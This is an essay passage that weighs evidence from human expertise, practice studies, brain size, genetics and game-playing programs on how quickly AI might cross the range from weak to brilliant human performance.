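Studying people who are already experts can't show whether they had unusual memories to begin with, so Chase and the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson tried to turn a novice into an expert. Their subject, called SF in the papers, was Steve Faloon, an undergraduate whose memory and intelligence were average for a student. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon published a first account in 1980, and *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) gives a longer one.

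An experimenter read out random digits, one per second, and SF repeated them in order. If he got them all right, the next sequence was one digit longer, and if he made a mistake, it was one digit shorter. He did this for about an hour a day, two to five days a week, for over two years. After more than 250 hours in the laboratory, his span had risen from 7 digits to about 80, four times the highest previously reported in the scientific literature.

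On the fourth day, SF said he had reached his limit. On the fifth, his digit span jumped. He was a good long-distance runner and had started to turn groups of digits into running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He later added other codes for groups that could not be times, remembering 896 as a very old man, aged 89.6, and 1943 as a year near the end of the Second World War. Another student, who had done about equally well for the first four days, never found such a system, hardly improved, and quit after a couple of weeks.

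Chase and Ericsson tested this explanation by choosing the digits themselves. When the sequences contained no running times, SF's span fell by 20 per cent, and on the first sequences of the session it fell almost to his original level. The drop would probably have been larger if he had not adapted during the session, for example by converting 564 into 6:04. When every group could be a running time, his span rose from 15.3 to 19.5.

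After three months of practice with digits, he had a memory span of about six for consonants. His short-term memory had not grown. He still coded digits in groups of three or four, and he never strung more than four groups together. Eighty digits in groups of four make twenty groups, too many to hold at once, so he arranged the groups into larger clusters. He had learned to remember digits by associating them with things he knew about running, and this method didn't work for random consonants.

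Digit span is one of the tasks in Wechsler's own IQ test. If the SD among adults is about 1.5 digits, SF's final span was nearly 50 SD above the mean, whereas Robert Wadlow's height was only 14 SD above it. Yet SF's improvement did not carry over even to remembering letters. A person's lead on one task, measured in SDs, can therefore be a very poor guide to their ability on others.

### How much of the spread is practice?

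Ericsson came to believe that expertise in general works like this. In 1993 he, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer asked violin students at a music academy how many hours they had practised alone. By the age of 20, the best group had practised for more than 10,000 hours on average, the good group for about 7,800 and the least accomplished for about 4,600. The psychologists called this deliberate practice. They concluded that people end up performing at different levels largely because they have done different amounts of it, and that experts could be rare even if innate talent were not.

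Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *Outliers* turned the first of those averages into a rule that 10,000 hours make an expert. Ericsson and his colleagues had made a similar claim in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007, writing that even very gifted people need at least ten years, or 10,000 hours, of intense training to win international competitions. Ericsson later denied that his research had found a magic number. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) reports that winning an international piano competition takes closer to 25,000 hours.

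The amount of practice needed to become a chess master also varies widely. In 2007 Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli published a survey of 90 members of a chess club in Buenos Aires. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, report that the players who became masters needed between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice, a ratio of almost 8 to 1. The correlation between hours of practice and chess rating was 0.42. Squaring it gives the share of the variance in ratings that practice explains, which is 18 per cent.

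*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara et al., 2014) combined 88 studies with 11,135 participants and found that practice explained 12 per cent of the overall variance in performance (Ericsson and Harwell quote the figure as 14). The share differed greatly between fields and was smallest in the professions, but the estimate for the professions comes from only 321 people and provides almost no evidence.

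Ericsson and Harwell replied that most of the 88 studies did not measure deliberate practice. In the original definition, a qualified teacher sets a goal for one student, who tries repeatedly to reach it and gets immediate feedback. Macnamara and colleagues had also counted many other activities, including competitions. In the studies that met Ericsson and Harwell's criteria, practice explained 29 per cent of the variance, or 61 per cent after they corrected for measurement error. Hambrick and colleagues object that Ericsson's definition kept changing. In 1998 he included exercises that performers design for themselves, but in 2016 he wrote that deliberate practice requires a teacher.

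Percentages of variance are hard to picture because variance is the square of the standard deviation (SD). If practice explains a share v of the variance, the SD among people who have all practised equally should still be √(1 − v) times the original SD.

| Estimate | Variance explained by practice | Spread left if all practised equally |
|---|---|---|
| Professions | under 1% | over 99% |
| Education | 4% | 98% |
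| Sports | 18% | 91% |
| Music | 21% | 89% |
| Games | 26% | 86% |
| Ericsson and Harwell | 29% | 84% |
| Ericsson and Harwell, corrected | 61% | 62% |

Even on the estimate most favorable to practice, more than half of the spread would remain. That estimate is also probably too high. The correction divides the observed share by the product of the two measures' reliabilities, which would have to be 0.48 to raise the share from 29 to 61 per cent. If each reliability were 0.8, the value that Hambrick and colleagues assumed for practice, the corrected share would be 45 per cent. If poor memory for past practice were hiding a strong relationship, practice should explain more of the variance in studies where people log their hours as they go. Macnamara and colleagues found that it explained less, 5 per cent in studies with logs and 20 per cent in studies with interviews, although the two groups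 of studies may also differ in other ways. The table is also based on the assumption that practice causes the difference. The psychologist Robert Sternberg pointed out that people tend to give up what they do badly, which would produce a correlation between practice and skill even if the extra hours did nothing.

Both sides agree that practice can enormously improve one person's performance, but Hambrick and colleagues stress that this has no direct bearing on the correlation between practice and performance across people. If everybody trained for 250 hours and went from recalling 7 digits to about 80, hours of practice would explain none of the remaining differences, since everyone would have trained for the same number of hours.

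These percentages also apply only to people who took up the activity. Practice accounts for most of the gap between a chess master and an adult who has never seen a chessboard, because nobody, however talented, can play a game without learning its rules.

### Child stars and adult champions

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) concludes that top young performers and top adult performers are nearly 90 per cent different people. It reviewed data on 34,839 adults who had reached international level in sport, science, music or chess. The finding holds when comparing international youth athletes with international adult athletes, and the world's top ten chess players under 14 with the top ten adults. This is surprising if talent explains much of what practice does not, because talent should then be visible early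 and the best children should become the best adults.

The figure sounds more dramatic than it is. Of the athletes who competed internationally as juniors, 18 per cent did so again as adults, and of the adults, 28 per cent had done so as juniors. Güllich and colleagues divide the number of people in both groups by the number in either:

overlap = 1 / (1/0.18 + 1/0.28 − 1) ≈ 0.12

This measure gives high figures even when the two groups overlap substantially. If half of the successful juniors had also succeeded as adults, and half of the successful adults had been successful juniors, the groups would still count as 67 per cent different. The review's most extreme figure is that children in the top 1 per cent on cognitive tests and adults in the top 5 per cent of earners are 99 per cent different people. That figure would have been at least 80 per cent even if every one of those children had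 become a top earner, because there are five times as many top earners.

Young athletes who compete internationally have 49 times the odds of competing internationally as adults that other young athletes have. They can still be a minority of adult internationals because there are so few of them. In a hypothetical country with 52,000 young athletes, 500 compete internationally, and 90 of those (18 per cent) do so again as adults. Only 0.45 per cent of the other 51,500 compete internationally as adults, but that is about 230 people, more than twice as many as the 90 who had also done so as juniors.

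Güllich and colleagues go further, finding that among the very top performers, the best adults had been the weaker children. Chess players who ranked among the world's top three between 2015 and 2024 had peak ratings 48 Elo points higher than those who ranked fourth to tenth, but at age 14 their ratings had been 62 points lower. This comparison includes only 24 players. Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry also had less influential early publications than nominees who never won.

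Michel Nivard, quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), argues that the negative relationship between junior and adult performance comes from looking only at elite performers. Suppose everyone has a junior score and an unrelated adult score, each from 1 to 10, and a list of top performers includes anyone whose scores total at least 16. Anyone on the list with a junior score of 6 must have an adult score of 10, while those with a junior score of 10 can have adult scores from 6 to 10, averaging 8. Weaker juniors on the list therefore appear to become better adult performers. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* reports that selection alone can produce such reversals, and supports this with simulations and data that follow chess players and athletes over time.

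Güllich and colleagues considered two other statistical explanations, the narrow range of scores at the top and the tendency of extreme scores to become less extreme when measured again. They rejected both as unable to explain a negative relationship. Selection can produce one if early success helps people get onto the list, as it does in the example. If selection depended only on adult performance, and the scores followed bell curves, a positive relationship would shrink but stay positive. Early success plausibly does help, since sports federations spend money on promising juniors and a scientist with an early reputation is easier to nominate. The reversal at the top is therefore weak evidence that slow starters have an advantage. The finding that most adult champions were not child stars does not depend on the reversal.

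### Calculators and savants

Calculating prodigies do long sums in their heads very quickly. Much of what they do looks like chunking. Chase and Ericsson note that these prodigies use their knowledge of mathematics to give numbers meaning, and that their digit spans are generally two or three times the normal span, as a side effect of the skill. Someone who knows 4,096 as 2 to the power of 12 can remember it as one item instead of four. The mathematician Alexander Aitken organised digits in groups of five, and the German calculator Gottfried Rückle used groups of six, which he split into two threes, so their groups were hardly larger than SF's.

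In 1980 the Indian calculator Shakuntala Devi multiplied two 13-digit numbers in 28 seconds. The method taught in schools would take 169 single-digit multiplications, or about six per second, before any adding up. One core of a cheap laptop can do about a billion such 13-digit products per second, or about 28 billion in the time Devi took to do one, a difference of more than ten orders of magnitude. The gap between Devi and an ordinary adult is far smaller. Someone who needed an hour with pencil and paper would take about 130 times as long as she did.

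Savants have one outstanding skill alongside a general disability, often autism. Some can name the day of the week for dates centuries away. This is easier than it seems, because there are only 14 possible calendars (a year can start on any of seven days, and it is either a leap year or not). Someone who had memorised all 14, and which years use each one, would have little left to calculate. Many savants can't explain their methods, so it is often unclear whether they do it this way. They do show that a person, like a pocket calculator, can be exceptional at one task without having high general ability.

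### What a record proves

One genuine case is enough to prove that a brain can do something. SF proved that a brain with an ordinary short-term memory can learn to repeat 80 digits, regardless of how other people perform. But the proof covers only the conditions of his case. It would have been weaker evidence about ordinary brains if he had started with an exceptional memory. SF was also a long-distance runner who coded digits as running times, so his case does not show that someone who knows nothing about running could do the same in 250 hours. A second long-distance runner later learned the same method. For builders of machines, such cases set a lower bound on what is physically possible, because the laws of physics must allow any task that a brain weighing about 1.4 kilograms and using about 20 watts can do.

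A record does not show the limit of human ability, because it can rise when more people try or when someone finds a better method. Before SF, the highest digit span in the literature was about 20. SF himself was sure on day four that he had reached his limit, but within a few years the record was about 80. Hambrick and colleagues report that by 2020 it was 547, about 27 times the record before SF.

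Even a true human limit need not apply to other kinds of minds. People have to take in digits through a short-term memory that holds three or four groups at a time, a limit computers don't have. The record of 547 digits fits into fewer than 230 bytes. A gigabyte of memory holds about 2.4 billion digits, which would take 76 years to read aloud at one digit per second.

Machines can beat people by ten orders of magnitude at arithmetic, but not at everything. In draughts, perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, which limits how far a machine can surpass the best players. A forecaster has to establish separately for each task how far performance can rise above the human record.

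### More practice than a lifetime holds

The slowest of the Buenos Aires masters needed 23,608 hours to reach that level, or about eight years at eight hours a day. Someone who learned a tenth as fast would have died before becoming a master. A machine that learned a thousand times more slowly than that slowest master would need nearly 24 million hours, or 2,700 years without a break. But 10,000 copies could finish in 98 days if they played in parallel and pooled what they learned. Learning too slow for a person to reach the top ranks may therefore only make a machine more expensive to train.

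Language models already get practice on this scale. A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2.2 billion words in 50 years. A model trained on 10 trillion words gets more than 4,500 times as much. How much this helps depends partly on transfer. SF's hundreds of hours of practice with digits did not help him remember consonants, so a system could practise one task for millions of hours and remain a beginner at the next. Varied training may transfer better. Güllich and colleagues suggest that people who practise several disciplines when young become better at learning, which might help explain why world-class adults had more varied training than those just below them. However, that evidence comes from the same comparisons among elites and has the same selection problem.

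Practice also helps less when the method is poor. The student who quit the digit-span experiment heard the same kind of sequences as SF but stopped improving because he or she kept rehearsing them as sounds. We also can't infer from human data where a machine's progress would level off, because nobody has practised anything for a million hours.

Macnamara and colleagues found that practice explained 24 per cent of the variance in performance in highly predictable activities, such as running, but only 4 per cent in unpredictable ones, such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. Those percentages describe differences between people, so they don't show how much more a machine would gain from practice in one kind of activity than in the other. Ericsson's conditions for good practice are a better guide. A program that plays chess or proves theorems can make an attempt, find out at once whether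 it worked, and try again millions of times a day. When the result of an attempt takes a year to arrive, as it can in medicine or business, extra computing power does little to shorten the wait unless somebody can build an accurate enough simulation.

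## Does the similarity of human brains make the range narrow?

People who have practised equally still differ, even though their brains follow nearly the same plan. Yudkowsky takes that shared plan as a reason to expect AI to pass very quickly from weak to brilliant human performance. With the missing steps filled in, the argument is:

1. All human brains have nearly the same design.
2. When two minds have nearly the same design, it takes little engineering work to get from a machine that performs like one to a machine that performs like the other.
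3. So getting from a village-idiot machine to an Einstein machine takes little work, compared with reaching the village idiot in the first place.
4. Developers will not slow down at that point.
5. So AI will cross the human range quickly.

*My Childhood Role Model* supplies the first premise and the picture, and mostly leaves the rest to the reader. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the comparison in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Bostrom uses it to illustrate how far a machine could surpass us, since the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. That is a claim about headroom. For speed, Bostrom has a formula:

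rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In these terms, steps 1 to 3 mean that recalcitrance is low between the village idiot and Einstein, and step 4 means that optimisation power doesn't fall. If effort doubled while difficulty halved, AI would improve four times as fast. Bostrom takes a fast or moderately fast rise to superintelligence seriously, but does not rule out a slow one.

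Bostrom argues in part that people may see every AI below human level as simply stupid, and so miss its progress from the level of a mouse to that of a chimp. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 online discussion of his book led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, objects that this explains how people could mistake easy progress for hard progress, but gives no reason to think that progress will be easy. People who missed the earlier progress would also be startled when AI reached the level of the village idiot, even if it had improved at a steady rate.

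### The chimp has the same parts

The first premise is true, but it is also nearly true of other animals. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay on Overcoming Bias pointed out that mice have all the brain parts it lists, so the same reasoning would place mice very close to Einstein. Yudkowsky himself writes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, with a larger prefrontal cortex and hardly any change in gross anatomy. If a list of parts determined a mind's place on the line, chimpanzees would also be close to Einstein.

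Yudkowsky explains why human and chimp brains look so alike. Complex machinery evolves one piece at a time. If gene variant B helps only animals that already have variant A, selection can't favour B until A is common, and a variant C that depends on both takes longer still to spread. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from chimps, which is too few for a new organ to evolve, however strongly selection favoured intelligence. We should therefore expect similar anatomy even if the difference in ability is enormous.

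DNA separates humans from chimps better. Two people differ at about one letter in 1,000, and a human and a chimp at about 12 in 1,000. This supports the order of the points on Yudkowsky's line, but a factor of twelve is smaller than the diagram suggests, and most of the differences have no effect on the brain.

Readers also objected that Einstein achieved vastly more than a village idiot. Yudkowsky replied with a thought experiment in which a virus kills so many clever people that the whole curve of ability shifts down by one SD. The next generation would still have physicists, including some who would have managed a McDonald's in the old world. Teachers would treat them as bright from childhood, and they would grow into the job. So part of the gap in achievement comes from rank rather than ability. But the virus would also make people with an IQ of 145 or above on the old scale about 43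 times rarer. Physics would survive, but the thought experiment can't settle whether it would still produce general relativity, because that depends on how much those few people matter.

### A yard full of rocket cars

The second premise is the weakest. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) asks the reader to imagine a yard of rocket cars that look almost identical, though some can drive at a few hundred miles per hour and others barely move. You are building your own car, which is still slower than all of them. Since the cars in the yard are so similar, you expect that once yours reaches two miles per hour, it will soon go very fast.

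The expectation is wrong because the slow cars are rocket cars with broken fuel tanks. They already contain nearly all the design work a fast car needs, so someone could fix one in an afternoon. Getting from the first car that goes faster than two miles per hour to a rocket car might take two centuries. The smartest people may likewise be better-made copies of the same design as everyone else, in which case the small difference between their brains and other people's is little evidence of how hard the design is to invent. Grace adds that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, yet nobody expected AI to match living people soon just because it had long ago become more capable than dead ones.

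Harmful mutations could be what breaks the fuel tanks. Every child is born with some new ones, and natural selection slowly removes them, because their carriers leave slightly fewer descendants. The stock that each person carries, called the mutational load, settles at the level where the two processes balance. If each child has U new mutations that slightly impair the brain, and each mutation reduces its carrier's number of children by a fraction s, a mutation lasts about 1/s generations. The average person then carries

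load = U / s

If each child has one new mutation and each mutation lowers fitness by 1 per cent (round numbers chosen for illustration), people carry 100 mutations on average, with an SD of about √100 = 10. If all the mutations do equal harm and nothing else affects ability, someone who carries 90 is one SD above the mean in ability. The luckiest person among 8 billion would still carry about 40. Only one person in 10^43 would carry none, and that person would be 10 SD above the mean.

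The spread in this calculation depends on how fast mutations arrive, how strongly selection removes them and how much harm each one does, not on how hard it is to design a better brain. AI Impacts therefore argues that people would differ noticeably in intelligence whether brains were easy or nearly impossible to improve, so we can't infer much from these differences. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would make it better. Grace allows that the spread would be informative if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly smarter human.

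Neither Grace nor AI Impacts offers genetic data. Geneticists have found that people with more rare, gene-damaging variants score slightly lower on cognitive tests on average. Common variants, upbringing and schooling also account for part of the spread, so mutational load is at most a partial explanation. But the reply only requires that mutations could plausibly produce a wide spread by themselves. If they could, a wide spread among similar brains is weak evidence that engineers can cross it easily.

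Some improvements to AI are repairs of this kind. A developer who fixes a bug in the training code may get a much better model after an afternoon's work. But if a model performs like a weak human when everything is working as intended, its developers have no such fault to fix. Premise 2 therefore doesn't hold in general, and without it the similarity of human brains gives no reason to expect AI to cross the human range either quickly or slowly.

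### The cake and the icing

Yudkowsky has a better argument that compares species instead of people. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first animals with brains to *Homo erectus*, and only about 1.8 million more to get from there to us. Humans and chimps share the vast majority of their neural architecture, so Yudkowsky calls human intelligence the icing on a chimpanzee cake. If engineers took 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished to see them take another 90 to reach ours.

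If engineering time were proportional to evolutionary time, and brains first appeared 500 million years ago, the last stage would take 80 × 1.8/500 ≈ 0.3 years, or less than four months. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that they are proportional. He claims that engineers should find each step easier than evolution did, because natural selection is slow and can't plan ahead. A gene that gives a 3 per cent advantage takes about

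2 × ln(500,000) / 0.03 ≈ 875 generations

to spread through a population of 500,000, or more than 20,000 years for humans, and it has a 94 per cent chance of dying out first.

But the early steps could be much easier for engineers than they were for evolution, and the last step only slightly easier, in which case both might take about 80 years. Yudkowsky considers this improbable because it requires a specific irregularity that nobody has observed. The history of computing gives some reason to take it more seriously, because the order of difficulty has been different for engineers than it was for evolution. In the 1940s computers could multiply faster than any person, and in 1997 one beat the world chess champion, but computers were still poor at recognising a cat in a photograph. Animals could see hundreds of millions of years before anyone could multiply.

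The argument also doesn't apply to the disputed part of the line, between the village idiot and Einstein. Evolution produced *Homo erectus* before us, but a village idiot and an Einstein can be born in the same year, so evolutionary time doesn't measure the distance between them.

### Alexander's attempts to reconcile theory and record

The conclusion also seems to conflict with the evidence from games, where programs took decades to get from mediocre to world-class play. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument very convincing, and later found Grace's data on game programs convincing too. In his Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, he looked for a theory that would fit both.

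He starts with mutational load but worries that it leaves too much unexplained, because whatever causes the variation between people, the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably greater than the gap between an average person and Einstein. The complaint is fair if mutational load is supposed to explain why chess programs improved so slowly, which it can't do. But mutational load doesn't have to explain that to work as an objection to premise 2.

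He next suggests that brains handle unfamiliar tasks very inefficiently. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one inside the game. It manages only a few operations per second, however fast the computer is. Human brains may have the same problem with unfamiliar tasks. They solve hard problems of motion whenever someone catches a ball, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. A bad chess player's brain would then be working like the girl's calculator, while a master, who sees familiar patterns at a glance, has found a way to use much more of the brain's computing power. The worst human players would be close to the worst possible, and the range of human ability would be wide in chess but perhaps narrow in the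 things that brains evolved to do.

Alexander bases his objection on driving. Recognising objects and steering around them should suit the brain's built-in abilities, but self-driving cars seemed to him to be stuck between the worst and best human drivers. The objection still holds because, although driverless taxis have since had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the cities where they operate, this took more than a decade of road testing.

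The third theory is that AI systems are superhuman at some parts of a task and subhuman at others, so their overall performance lands in the human range. Self-driving cars already had quicker reactions than people and never got lost, but they handled ice and stray animals badly. After Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, people could still find positions that confused computers, and teams of a human and a computer could beat either alone. This unevenness is central to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026). They expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities even within a single domain, and to make surprising errors that few people would make.

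Yudkowsky could be right that the human range is narrow for each skill a task requires, but wrong about the task as a whole, because uneven progress across the skills can make the range look wide. For example, a task might require five skills. AI crosses the human range in each within a year, but reaches the bottom of the range in a new one only every four years. It then takes seventeen years to go from reaching the bottom of the range in the first skill to beating the best people at all five. For much of that time, its overall performance may be somewhere between a weak human's and a strong one's.

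Alexander accepts that abilities are uneven, but finds it surprising that the average lands within the human range so often. A commenter, alexsloat, gave a good answer, which is that people hold contests between humans and computers only where both sides have a chance. Nobody holds a contest in filling out spreadsheets, because the computer would always win, or in charming voters, because the computer would always lose (as of 2017).

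### What if the range really is wide?

Alexander's last theory is that the naive picture was right. He invents a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Humans are so far above other animals that a badly impaired human can be much less able than Einstein and still much more able than a chimp. An AI project that gains 4 points a year reaches the chimp after five years, the village idiot after about twelve and Einstein after fifty, so it spends most of those fifty years in the human range.

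The slow crossing depends on AI gaining points at a steady rate. If its score doubled every five years instead, AI would go from 50 to 200 in ten years rather than 37 years. We can't tell from invented scores which kind of progress to expect.

Alexander looked for real data in the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the typical brain size for its body size. Mice score 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimp is larger as a ratio (a factor of 5, against 3 from chimp to human), but the step from chimp to human is larger as a difference (5 units against 2). He doesn't know which comparison to use, and the quotient can't settle this because it isn't a measure of intelligence.

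Learning experiments at least put people and animals on the same scale. In one 1960s experiment, monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn to pick the odd object out of a set, chimps 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. The gap between the children and the best humans (622 trials) is nearly as large as the gap between the monkeys and the children (710), and it is much larger as a ratio (5.5 versus 1.9). Some of the gap between the humans probably reflects age, since the slowest were small children. The experiment also doesn't test most of what made Einstein unusual, because it uses a task that monkeys can learn.

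Alexander's only objection to the wide range is a feeling that it "can't possibly be true", and he answers it by comparing human intelligence to the size of whales. Two subspecies of blue whale differ in size by more than a bacterium differs from an elephant, because once whales had a niche that rewarded size and a body plan that could grow, they kept getting bigger. Human intelligence may have evolved in the same way, which would make the differences between people large compared with those between less intelligent species.

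If the human range is wide, AI may take longer to cross it, which is reassuring, but may also be able to go far beyond it, which is alarming. Evolution would have come a long way quickly, so intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. Alexander compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but can be made bigger by adding more hydrogen. He objected that AI did not work this way, since better chess engines and self-driving cars took a lot of work. Language models have since become more like the bomb, because developers have improved them largely by adding computation and data.

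### Do bigger brains help?

If intelligence scales like that, people with larger brains should be more intelligent, and on average they are slightly more so. Yudkowsky cites a correlation of about 0.3 from a 2005 meta-analysis. The largest recent meta-analysis, by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues in 2022, combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24. The estimate ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on which studies they included and how they analysed them.

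A correlation of 0.24 means that brain size accounts for about 6 per cent of the variance in IQ. Brain volume has an SD of roughly 10 per cent of the mean, so someone whose brain is 10 per cent larger than average scores 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 points higher on average, and someone with a brain 25 per cent larger scores 9 points higher. Size may not cause all of this difference. As Yudkowsky notes, a well-nourished child with few parasites could grow both a larger brain and a better one. Comparing siblings removes many such influences, and James Lee and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.18 when they did this in 2019.

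Alexander used brain size to make a rough estimate of the range of human intelligence. In a sample of 46 men, brain volumes ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a difference of 450. Chimp brains are between 275 and 500, so the smallest human brain was 550 to 775 larger. He concluded that Einstein might be about as far from the village idiot as the idiot is from a chimp. But the largest and smallest values in a sample of 46 are typically about 4.4 SD apart, which predicts an IQ difference of only 16 points at a correlation of 0.24 between brain size and IQ. The man with the largest brain was probably not the most intelligent in the sample. Einstein's brain weighed 1,230 grams, no more than an ordinary man's.

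Forecasters nevertheless use the correlation to estimate how many SDs an AI system gains from each tenfold increase in scale. A contributor to Econlib gives the underlying argument that traits such as neuron counts vary with ability among people, and engineers could push them far beyond the human range, for instance to ten times as many neurons. That hope is reasonable, but the data cover brains within about 30 per cent of the average, all grown by the same biological programme. We can't tell from them whether the gains continue at ten times the size, or what would have to change to keep so large a brain working.

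Other animals show that a bigger brain alone is not enough for greater intelligence. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, suspects that intelligence may run into a wall of exponentially growing complexity, which could explain why whales and elephants have bigger brains than ours without being superintelligent. Elephants are a poor example, because nearly all their extra neurons are in the cerebellum, and their cortex has only about a third as many neurons as ours. Long-finned pilot whales are a better example, with about twice as many neurons in the neocortex as humans have. But it is also possible that the whales have worse algorithms, or use their neurons for something we don't test.

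Yudkowsky thinks algorithms also explain most of our lead over chimps, whose brains are about a quarter the size of ours. If scaling up an ape's brain fourfold were enough to make a human, evolution would have done it much sooner, because organs can change size quickly under strong selection.

The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. When our ancestors evolved a more efficient way of thinking, a smaller brain could have done the same work, leaving more energy for the immune system. Their brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky concludes that the better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. If AI behaves the same way, each improvement in algorithms also increases the return on computing power. He concedes that we can infer very little from this about how large the returns are, so it is evidence only about the direction of the effect.

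### One hundred standard deviations

The physicist Stephen Hsu has estimated that combining the best gene variants people already carry could raise human cognitive ability to about 100 SD above the mean without a larger skull. Alexander cites this estimate in support of a wide range.

The simplest version assumes that 10,000 variants affect intelligence. Each comes in a helpful and an unhelpful form, both equally common. People inherit each one independently, and all the effects are equal and add up. The average person then has 5,000 helpful forms, just as 10,000 coin tosses give 5,000 heads on average. The SD of the count is

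√(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50

The best possible genome has all 10,000, which is 5,000 more than average, and 5,000 ÷ 50 = 100 SD. For any number of variants N, the same steps give

(N/2) ÷ (√N/2) = √N

The square root appears because thousands of helpful forms offset thousands of unhelpful ones in an ordinary person, so people differ by only a few dozen or a few hundred helpful forms. The ideal genome has only helpful forms, 5,000 more than average. Each adds only a fiftieth of an SD, or 0.3 IQ points, but together the extra 5,000 add 1,500 points. Chance would produce such a person once in about 10^3010 births, so the result is better read as 5,000 improvements, each of a size that geneticists could in principle measure.

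The assumptions matter a great deal. When a fraction q of the copies are unhelpful, the formula becomes √(Nq/(1 − q)):

| Share of copies that are unhelpful | Best genome, in SDs above the mean |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100 |
| 10% | 33 |
| 1% | 10 |

The last row repeats the earlier example of mutational load, with 100 harmful variants per person. If selection has already made most harmful variants rare, the average person is much closer to the ideal than Hsu's figure suggests. Assuming that all variants have equal effects also gives the largest figures. If effect sizes instead followed an exponential distribution, with many small effects and a few large ones, the figure in the first row would fall from 100 to 71.

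More seriously, the effects may not keep adding up. Geneticists estimate them from people who are almost all within a few SD of the mean, and nearly any curve looks straight over a short enough range. For height, geneticists have found about 12,000 associated variants, and the same arithmetic puts the tallest possible man about 110 SD above the mean, at more than nine metres. Weight grows with the cube of height but the cross-section of a bone grows only with the square, so his bones would have to bear over five times the normal load per square centimetre. Physical limits would prevent further growth long before that height, regardless of how many height-increasing variants he carried. Brains could face similar limits on energy, heat or wiring.

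Breeders have pushed other traits surprisingly far, though. From 1896 onwards, researchers in Illinois bred maize for oil and raised the kernel's oil content from about 5 per cent to about 20 per cent, well above that of any plant they started with. Hsu's conclusion about headroom would hold even if nine tenths of the 100 SD gain disappeared, because the remaining 10 SD would still be well above the 6.3 SD of the best person alive. So it is plausible that brains of the human design could be considerably better than any that have existed, although nobody has evidence from that far above the average.

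### What each cause would mean for AI

AI Impacts suggests that people could learn more from human variation if they knew where it comes from. For example, if a new brain architecture were spreading through the population and making people smarter, architectural improvements would probably be fairly easy to find.

| Main cause of differences between people | What it would imply for improving AI |
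|---|---|
| Harmful mutations | Very little, since repairing a known design is easier than inventing a better one |
| Many common variants whose effects add up | Small changes to a working design may accumulate a long way |
| Brain size | More computation helps, by an uncertain amount |
| More energy spent on thinking | More computation helps substantially |
| New brain architecture | Better designs are not too hard to find |
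| More efficient use of the same hardware | A better way of representing a task could bring a sudden gain |
| Practice and education | More or better training helps |

Differences in brain architecture are the least likely explanation for differences in human cognitive ability, because a complex new design would take far too many generations to spread. Brain size is a real but minor cause. Most of the genetic variation in ability seems to come from a very large number of variants with tiny effects, some common and some rare. The more of this variation comes from rare harmful variants, the less we can infer from the human range about how hard it is to build better machines.

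Even where the implication is favourable, the effort required differs between genomes and AI. Evolution found the helpful variants by testing them on billions of people, so building Hsu's ideal genome only requires combining them. An AI developer starts without a list of helpful changes, but can try a change in days and keep it if it works. The developer can also copy the result exactly, whereas a human genius passes on half of a lucky combination of variants to each child.

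## How game programs crossed the human range and went past it

It is hard to infer from brains and genomes how quickly AI will cross the human range, but AI has already crossed it in several games. AI Impacts has collected the dates for these games and for two non-game tasks.

| Task | Bottom of the range | Top of the range | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Novice, 1957 | Highest human rating, 2006 | 49 |
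| Go | Beginner, 1987 or earlier | World number one, 2017 | Over 30 |
| Draughts | Beginner, between 1956 and 1961 | Level with the world champion, 1994 | 33 to 38 |
| StarCraft | Newcomer, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 20 |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | Just below eye doctors, 1996 | Eye doctors, 2016 | 20 |
| Naming objects in photographs | Untrained adult, 2012 | Practised adult, 2015 | 3 |

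Most of the crossings took decades, but every row depends on a judgement about when to start and stop the clock.

### Starting and stopping the clock

The chess dates come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). In 1957 Alex Bernstein's program became the first that could play a complete game. Its rating was supposedly about 800, the level of a human novice, but that figure has no traceable source. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, a rating no human has ever matched. AI Impacts had earlier estimated that chess programs took roughly forty years to go from 1300 to 2800, but it read this off a graph drawn before 1993, so the last part of the line was a fairly accurate forecast rather than a record of actual ratings.

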